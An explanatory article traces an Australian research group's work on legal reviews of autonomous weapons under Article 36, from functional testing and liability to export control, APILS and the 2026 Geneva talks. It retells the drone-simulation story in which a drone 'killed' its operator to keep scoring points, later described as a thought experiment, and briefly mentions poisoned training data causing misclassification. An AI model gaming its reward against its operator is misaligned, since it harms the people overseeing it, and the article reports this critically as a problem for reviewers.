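Sanders and Copeland concluded that the traditional method was not enough for autonomous weapon systems. They proposed that reviewers identify each function of the system that engages the law of armed conflict, list the rules that apply to it, and record how well it performs under different conditions. The resulting table might have a row for distinguishing civilian objects from military ones, with entries for light, distance, obstruction and terrain. In their example, a drone can identify a target to the required standard from 300 metres in clear air but only from 30 metres through smoke or cloud. The reviewer would approve the drone with a restriction for smoke and cloud, and the state would then need a way to enforce that restriction.

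Copeland developed this into a "functional review" step, the main proposal of his doctoral thesis, *The Article 36 legal review of weapons enhanced by AI (autonomous weapons)*. The reviewer tests the software in realistic scenarios, assesses the legal risk in each, decides how much human control the system needs and confirms who is responsible for it. Copeland also proposed that the review continue throughout the weapon's life. Lawyers would first tell the designers what the law requires, then, before any use in war, decide whether the weapon is lawful, and then monitor it in service.

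His approach narrows the old disagreement over whether the machine or the commander has to follow the rules. The group's October 2020 explainer, *Autonomous weapon systems*, put the duty on the commander, who had to take the weapon's expected behaviour into account. But a commander can do this only if someone has measured how the machine behaves, so a reviewer ends up testing the machine against the targeting rules.

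### Why software is hard to review

The first difficulty is deciding how good the software has to be. Sanders and Copeland cited the *Galić* case, in which the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a standard of "reasonable belief" that a target was lawful. They thought a state might choose to hold a machine to a higher standard. Either standard is hard to convert into a test score, because the same accuracy can mean very different things in different places.

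Suppose a system correctly recognises 95 per cent of military vehicles and wrongly classifies 5 per cent of civilian ones as military. On a road with 20 military vehicles and 1,000 civilian ones, it would pick out 19 military vehicles and 50 civilian ones, so most of its targets would be unlawful. In a desert with no civilian traffic, it would not misclassify any civilian vehicles. A reviewer can therefore learn little from the accuracy rates alone about whether using the system would be lawful, which is a strong argument for Copeland's insistence on testing each function in context.

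The second difficulty is that nobody can test every situation, because the software is complex and often opaque and battlefields are chaotic. A system may also do well on its tests for the wrong reasons. In 2023 the podcast Law and the Future of War discussed a widely reported story about a simulation in which an American drone earned points for destroying missile sites, and killed its operator because the operator sometimes told it to hold fire. The US Air Force colonel who told the story later said that it was a thought experiment and that no such simulation had taken place. The problem is still real for reviewers, since a drone trained on that scoring system could destroy every missile site in its tests and be unusable.

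Weapons that keep learning after approval are harder to review. Sanders and Copeland suggested that lawyers in the field could assess small changes, while larger ones, such as the introduction of machine learning, would go back to senior levels of government. This works only if somebody notices the change in time, and a weapon that adapts while out of radio contact could attack before anyone knows it needs another review. A state can avoid most of the problem by freezing the software before deployment, but it then loses the advantage of a weapon that adapts.

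Goussac and Liivoja also raised some practical problems in Articles of War's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025). Armed forces increasingly buy AI as a service with continual updates, so there may be no single moment at which to review it. The manufacturer owns much of the performance data, and contracts may stop the state from getting it. Some important systems, such as software that only gathers intelligence, are not obviously weapons. Goussac and Liivoja advised states not to be too legalistic about what counts as a weapon, and to look at whether international law regulates what the system does.

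In March 2024 Copeland reported that the Australian Defence Force had added a part on emerging technology, based on his functional review step, to its internal guide to legal reviews, and would trial the step over the next 12 to 24 months. This is the clearest case of the group's research changing military practice. It is weaker evidence that the method is good, because Copeland was by then running the Defence Force's international law directorate.

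### Can reviews take the place of new rules?

At first, the countries keenest on legal reviews in Geneva were also the most opposed to a treaty, so campaigners suspected that reviews were an excuse for doing nothing. The British organisation Article 36 (2016) welcomed efforts to improve and spread reviews but argued that reviews were not a sufficient response to autonomous weapons. The Australian Human Rights Commission called them "a necessary, but not a sufficient, safeguard" in *Modernising defence must respect international humanitarian law*, published in The Strategist. It complained that reviews were inflexible and that nothing made states comply.

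Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders published the article *The utility of weapons reviews in addressing concerns raised by autonomous weapon systems* in 2022. In shorter pieces on the subject, they make a fairly modest case for reviews. A review can stop a state from fielding a weapon that is unlawful in itself, restrict one that is lawful only in some conditions, and influence the design while it is still cheap to change. It cannot guarantee that people will use the weapon lawfully, and it does nothing about states that do not carry out reviews. Sanders and Cavdarski wrote in 2024 that reviews were not a "panacea".

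Liivoja gave the most direct answer to the critics in *Protracted Debate, Incremental Progress, Unexpected Outcomes*, published in Articles of War. He accepted that there had been good reasons for scepticism, since only a handful of states appeared to conduct reviews, fewer published them, and each applied its own interpretation of the law. But he called reviews versus new rules a false choice. If states agreed to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, or to require a certain kind of human control, someone would still have to check whether a particular weapon complied. He thought a new treaty would have a negligible effect without effective national reviews.

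This argument shows convincingly that a treaty would need reviews, but it does not resolve the critics' complaint that reviews need a treaty. One of the tasks in Copeland's functional review is to determine the appropriate level of human control. States have argued about this in Geneva for a decade, and without an agreed rule each reviewing state decides this for itself, usually in secret.

During the negotiations that produced Additional Protocol I, some states proposed an international body to assess new weapons, but the idea did not win wide support, and Article 36 left reviews to each state. Liivoja has since moved somewhat towards the critics' view, at least in emphasis. In *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, Goussac and Liivoja (2026) described reviews as "essential but insufficient".

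### The survey and the Sydney meetings

Cavdarski, Sanders and Liivoja surveyed what states had told the GGE on LAWS about legal reviews. They read every written submission that states made between 2013 and 2023, and some from others, such as the ICRC and the European Union. They sorted the material into six themes, including the standards for a review, the changes to a weapon that should trigger a new review, and the independence of the reviewers. They published two versions of the results in 2023.

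In *State Submissions on the Legal Review of AWS and Possible Good Practices* (2024), published in Articles of War, Sanders and Cavdarski wrote that states' positions had shown "little nuance or development" since the debate began. In the same month Liivoja described legal reviews as one of the GGE's main areas of agreement. He noted that the GGE's 2023 report, which all the participating states accepted, lists matters that a reviewer should consider, such as a weapon's technical performance, its intended use and the types of target. The two accounts are compatible, because states readily agreed that reviews are useful but most said little about how to do one.

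The Australian Defence Force held an expert meeting in Sydney on 28–30 March 2023 to work on practical questions, with participants from governments, universities, industry and the ICRC. They set aside the argument about a treaty, reasoning that states would need to review these weapons whatever happened in Geneva. They discussed how much a reviewer needs to know about the setting in which a weapon will operate, what kind of modification should lead to a fresh review, and where a review ends and a lawyer's advice during operations begins. They also developed the survey's 18 discussion points into 30 "elements of possible good practice". According to The Strategist's *I, Killer Robot*, the participants concluded that more openness and information sharing were key to getting more states to conduct reviews.

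Copeland chaired a second meeting on 16–18 April 2024. Experts from Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Singapore, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States spent the first day describing how their countries conduct reviews. They then discussed the need for common definitions, what role manufacturers should play and the security of the weapons. In *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Wolf, Sanders, Liivoja and colleagues (2024) reported that state practice was still "far from universal", but that the meetings had built a community of like-minded states and specialists.

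"Like-minded" is a fair description of the participants, but their similarity was also the meetings' main limitation. The guest list did not include China or Russia, and lawyers from states that already take reviews seriously need the least persuading. Australia did try to reach a wider audience. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, it submitted a working paper about the two meetings to the GGE on LAWS on 23 August 2024. A third meeting followed in 2025.

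The group also published reports on two workshops in 2024. Sanders, Hartridge and Liivoja wrote the report on assurance, which means gathering enough evidence to justify relying on a system. Sanders, Cavdarski and Liivoja wrote the report on responsibility for autonomous military systems.

### Liability and unlawful orders

Responsibility was mainly Walker-Munro's subject. He was interested in who should pay or be punished after something goes wrong, whereas a legal review takes place beforehand. In 2022 he published an article arguing for civil liability for autonomous military systems in Australia, and another on strict liability for their manufacturers as a form of regulation. The University of Queensland lists both among the group's papers.

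Under strict liability, an injured person does not have to prove that the maker was careless. In an ordinary product case, showing that a defect caused the harm is usually enough. This is attractive for autonomous systems because very few victims could trace an error through millions of lines of software and show that a particular engineer should have caught it. The prospect of paying damages also gives manufacturers a reason to make their products safer.

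There are serious obstacles, though. Civilians injured in a foreign war can rarely sue a company in Australia. The manufacturer may have built exactly what the government ordered, and could reasonably say that the government should pay. Defects are also hard to define in a product meant to destroy things. A vehicle that runs over a soldier at a training base is a much easier case than a drone that hits the wrong house.

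In a 2023 article on superior orders, Walker-Munro asked whether there is a duty to disobey where autonomous systems are involved. Soldiers generally cannot excuse a war crime by saying that they were following orders if the order was manifestly (obviously) unlawful, such as an order to shoot prisoners. An order to launch an autonomous weapon may look ordinary even if the weapon is likely to attack civilians, because the soldier may know very little about how it chooses its targets. If the order goes directly to a machine, there may be nobody able to refuse it.

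He then worked on blame more generally, publishing an article with Assaad in 2023 on blameworthiness when people and machines work as a team. That October, he and Hartridge gave a paper in The Hague on who is liable when military AI goes wrong, according to the programme of the Asser Institute's *DILEMA 2023 Conference* (2023).

### Exports

Sanders also studied export control, the system of permits that governs the sale of weapons and military technology abroad. It matters for autonomous systems partly because the exporting state's legal review does not cover the buyer's use. The exporting state checks a weapon against its own treaty obligations and plans for using it, but the buyer may have different obligations and intend to use it somewhere very different. The buyer should conduct its own review, but may have little to rely on except the seller's test results.

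On 24 November 2023, early in the war in Gaza, she wrote for a general audience in The Conversation that Australians knew "very little" about their country's weapons exports. In 2024 she published a journal article on how Australia's export controls deal with critical technologies. That year she, Liivoja and four colleagues also made a submission to a parliamentary inquiry into the Department of Defence's annual report.

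In her article, she criticised government secrecy about arms while working in a group that depended on defence money. In the dispute over defence funding, this is some evidence that the money did not keep the researchers quiet. The evidence would be stronger if she had criticised the autonomous systems that the funder was helping to build.

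## After the defence funding ended, 2024–2026

The ethics and law programme ended in June 2024, and so did the grant that had paid for most of the group's research. The University of Queensland's law school published the podcast until July 2024. The Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security (APILS) has published it since, under the same name, Law and the Future of War. Sanders and McKenzie edit it.

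### The institute that took over

The Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security (APILS) is separate from the university but shares several people with it. Liivoja and Sanders are both directors of APILS, according to their university profiles. On its social media account, the institute describes its purpose as advancing law "as a means for achieving sustainable regional and international security", but its known publications are mostly about weapons reviews.

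It is unclear who founded APILS, when, or who pays for it. It existed by July 2024, when it took over the podcast, and it was publishing under its own name by 26 August. The dates and the shared staff suggest that Liivoja and his colleagues wanted somewhere to continue their work once the programme closed, but none of them appears to have said so publicly.

A webinar on 21 November 2024 launched Copeland's book on his functional approach to legal reviews. According to the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security's (APILS) *A functional approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Liivoja hosted it, Sanders moderated, and Copeland and Jevglevskaja were on the panel, all four for APILS. The other panellists were Goussac, by then at SIPRI, and Wen Zhou of the ICRC's legal division. Vanessa Wood, Australia's ambassador for arms control and counter-proliferation, was scheduled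 to give the opening remarks.

So these researchers stayed close to government after the defence grant ended. The earlier doubts about independence from a defence funder also apply to APILS and are harder to settle because its funding sources are unclear.

### The third expert meeting and the portal

Work on legal reviews continued with few interruptions. In August 2024 APILS released a draft of *Good Practices in the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, timed for the GGE's second session that year and a Seoul summit on responsible military AI. The draft presumably developed from the 30 "elements of possible good practice" from the first Sydney meeting.

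A year later the final version had still not appeared. In an August 2025 post for Articles of War, Goussac and Liivoja described it as forthcoming, with a title that now covered the review of all weapons. Their co-authors were Copeland, Jevglevskaja, Sanders and Wolf. All six had worked on the Sydney meetings or the reports of them.

Goussac and Liivoja previewed some of the advice. If a review finds that the normal use of a system would be unlawful, that finding should override any advice in favour of using it. If the review finds the system lawful, the official in charge should still consider technical, strategic and ethical advice before approving it. They also warned that armed forces are under pressure to buy AI faster. A review takes time and needs test results, so a state that has not decided in advance where reviews fit into a faster process may be unable to fit one in.

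The Australian government, in collaboration with APILS, convened the third expert meeting on 10–11 March 2025 at the Palais des Nations, the UN's headquarters in Geneva. The United Nations' *Expert Meeting on Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) lists the room and opening time. The GGE had finished its first session of the year days before. The change of venue was sensible because far more governments have diplomats in Geneva than had sent experts to Sydney, but it is unclear how much the move widened attendance.

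Copeland and Liivoja wrote the report, which APILS published that September as *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). It describes how states currently conduct reviews, and also surveys academic research and projects outside government. The authors were affiliated with APILS, the University of Queensland and Article 36 Legal, which is presumably Copeland's. By then, the university's only remaining role in the project was to employ one of them. Contributors came from a foreign ministry, the ICRC, SIPRI, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy and three universities.

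APILS also runs an Information Portal on the Legal Review of Weapons, with Liivoja as general editor. Such a portal is needed because few states publish anything about their reviews, so a government setting up its first review process has few examples to follow. It is unclear whether governments use the portal.

Liivoja and Sanders did similar work for the UN. With Penny Saultry, they wrote a 2025 guide to implementing the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which the GGE meets.

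### Does the research group still exist?

No public source says that the group has closed. There is also very little recent evidence that it is active.

In August 2026, the University of Queensland still had a page that described the group's research in the present tense. But the page listed as partners UNSW Canberra, whose part in the programme ended in 2021, and Trusted Autonomous Systems, whose funding ended in 2024. It is therefore weak evidence of what the group was doing in 2026.

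An undated biography from HCSS, a research institute in The Hague, describes Liivoja as the group's current leader. It gives a 2021 volume as his latest co-edited book, but he co-edited another, *Law, Language, and Warfare*, in 2025. The biography was probably written before that book came out, and possibly while the programme was still running.

Liivoja's University of Queensland profile is better evidence. In December 2026 it listed him as a director of APILS and editor of its portal, and did not mention Law and the Future of War. All the grants on it were under "past funding", and the last was for the ethics and law programme. His articles from July and October 2026 give the law school and APILS as his affiliations.

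The group most likely stopped working as a team when the money ran out, without anyone formally closing it. Massingham, McKenzie and Walker-Munro had all taken jobs elsewhere, and Sanders was an adjunct. Of the main members, only Liivoja clearly still had a regular post at Queensland at the end of 2026. The group's name survives mainly as the title of a podcast that the university no longer publishes.

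### What a legal review cannot do

Liivoja had argued for years that campaigners undervalued legal reviews. In July 2026, he and Goussac set out why states need these reviews and why reviews alone are not enough.

Goussac and Liivoja began with the legal duty to conduct reviews, which Article 36 imposes only on parties to Additional Protocol I. Several states with very active armed forces have not joined the protocol. The United States and Israel conduct reviews as national policy but do not accept that any treaty or customary rule obliges them to. Goussac and Liivoja argued that the duty also follows from Article 1 common to the four Geneva Conventions, under which states promise to respect the law of armed conflict and ensure respect for it. On this view, a state that fields a military AI system without checking whether it can be used lawfully has not taken a reasonable step to prevent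 violations.

Common Article 1 has two advantages over Article 36 as a basis for reviews. It is not limited to a "new weapon, means or method of warfare", so it can cover software that nobody would call a weapon. It also continues to apply after a system enters service, which matters for software that changes with each update. Its disadvantage is that it does not mention reviews, so a state could accept a general duty to take reasonable steps and still maintain that its existing training and supervision were enough.

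Their other reason for calling reviews essential was diplomatic. Inspectors can check compliance with chemical weapons treaties, but no such arrangement exists for military AI, so national reviews are the main way for a state to show others that its systems can be used lawfully. Goussac and Liivoja thought a state could do this by explaining when it conducts reviews and what standards it applies, without revealing any results. This would give other governments some reassurance, but not much, since a state can publish a good procedure and follow it poorly.

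Goussac and Liivoja then described how AI makes reviews less effective. Some of the problems, such as constant updates and manufacturers' control of the data, were familiar from their earlier work. They added that a reviewer may have to consider much more than the law of armed conflict, including human rights law if forces use the system outside an armed conflict, and the law on when states may use force if the system informs a decision to act in self-defence. An enemy could also tamper with the training data to make a system misclassify certain targets, which ordinary tests would not reveal.

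Better methods could reduce these problems, but Goussac and Liivoja thought the more basic limit was that a review only applies the law as it stands. States cannot use one to decide how much human involvement the law should require or which uses of AI they should forbid. Because each state reviews its own systems, reviews do not lead states to a shared interpretation either. Although this concedes a good deal to campaigners, Goussac and Liivoja still thought that new rules would need reviews, as Liivoja had argued before, and that experience of conducting reviews would help states write better rules.

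The limits of Article 36 are especially clear for decision support systems, which recommend targets and leave the decision to a person. McKenzie and Liivoja's Wellington paper in July 2026 was about these systems. Because a person makes the final choice, they are not usually considered autonomous weapon systems, and a government could plausibly say that they are not weapons at all. Yet if an officer approves a system's suggestions after a few seconds' thought, the system may have more influence on who dies than some weapons that count as autonomous.

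### Can "predictability" be a legal standard?

States meeting in Geneva have considered a rule requiring autonomous weapon systems to be "adequately predictable". Liivoja examined the idea in a 2026 article for the *Australian Army Journal*. According to Legal Theory Blog's summary, *Liivoja on Predictability in the Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the GGE repeatedly discussed this wording but failed to agree on it, and national policies on military AI mostly avoid the term.

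Liivoja traced how "predictability", originally an engineering term for how a system behaves, became a possible legal requirement in the GGE's discussions. He distinguished technical from operational predictability. Roughly, a system is technically predictable if it responds consistently to the same inputs, and operationally predictable if the people using it can foresee what it will do on a particular mission. For example, a weapon that always attacks any vehicle above a certain temperature is highly predictable technically, but a commander who sends it into a valley without knowing what traffic is there cannot predict what it will hit.

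Liivoja saw two advantages in a predictability standard. It has a basis in existing law, since nobody can take precautions against effects they cannot foresee, and engineers can test for at least part of it. But he noted that the term is open-ended and that criteria are hard to set in advance. A level of predictability adequate for a weapon guarding a ship in open water could be far too low in a city.

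Predictability is also hard to separate from other qualities, such as reliability. Suppose a weapon misidentifies one target in ten in tests. It is unreliable, but its commander can predict the overall error rate quite well, though not which attack will go wrong. A rule that required only predictability might allow the weapon.

Liivoja's remaining objection, that armed forces gain from being unpredictable to the enemy, seems weaker. A commander can know what a weapon will do while the enemy does not. The objection is stronger if the enemy can capture and study the weapon, because a system that always responds the same way is then easier to deceive.

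He concluded that any future agreement should spell out what predictability requires, not just use the word. This is good advice for legal reviewers, who cannot test a weapon against an undefined term. It will be difficult to follow in Geneva, where agreement often depends on vague wording. States could not agree even on "adequately predictable", and a precise definition would give them more to object to.

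### The Geneva talks in 2026

The GGE works by consensus, so every participating state must accept the wording of its final report, as Just Security explained. Its mandate was to work out elements of an instrument without prejudging what kind of instrument it would be, according to UNODA. States had submitted dozens of working papers, and some had proposed complete protocols. Liivoja published an article titled *Crunch time for the discussion about autonomous weapons* days before the last session of 2026 began.

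The session ended in September with a report that *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) called heavily watered down. The Convention's Seventh Review Conference, a five-day meeting of the treaty's parties in November, had to decide what to do next. Early that week, a clear majority supported negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year.

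The proposal became weaker during the week. By Thursday evening, delegations had suggested replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". Another heavily qualified sentence implied that the result would mainly clarify or codify existing law, with new rules only "where necessary". At about 2 am on Saturday, states were considering a text that still mentioned negotiation and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both. By 3:30 am, the text included neither, and the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose content and legal status remain undecided.

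Løvold clearly wants a treaty, and he blames the United States as well as Russia. His account of the earlier drafting supports blaming both, but the objections he reports from the final night are all Russian. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, similarly reported that the 128 parties could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

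The outcome leaves open the questions that Goussac and Liivoja had said reviews could not answer, so each government that conducts reviews will keep answering them on its own. This may not change even if the new process succeeds, because an instrument that only restates existing law would give reviewers little new.

Løvold thinks states that want binding rules must now pursue them outside the Convention. The Ottawa Convention on anti-personnel mines is a precedent. Its supporters negotiated it separately after consensus talks had produced only limited restrictions. The resulting treaty was much stronger, but Russia and the United States never joined. A treaty on autonomous weapons made the same way would probably not bind either country, leaving their own legal reviews as one of the few checks on what they build.
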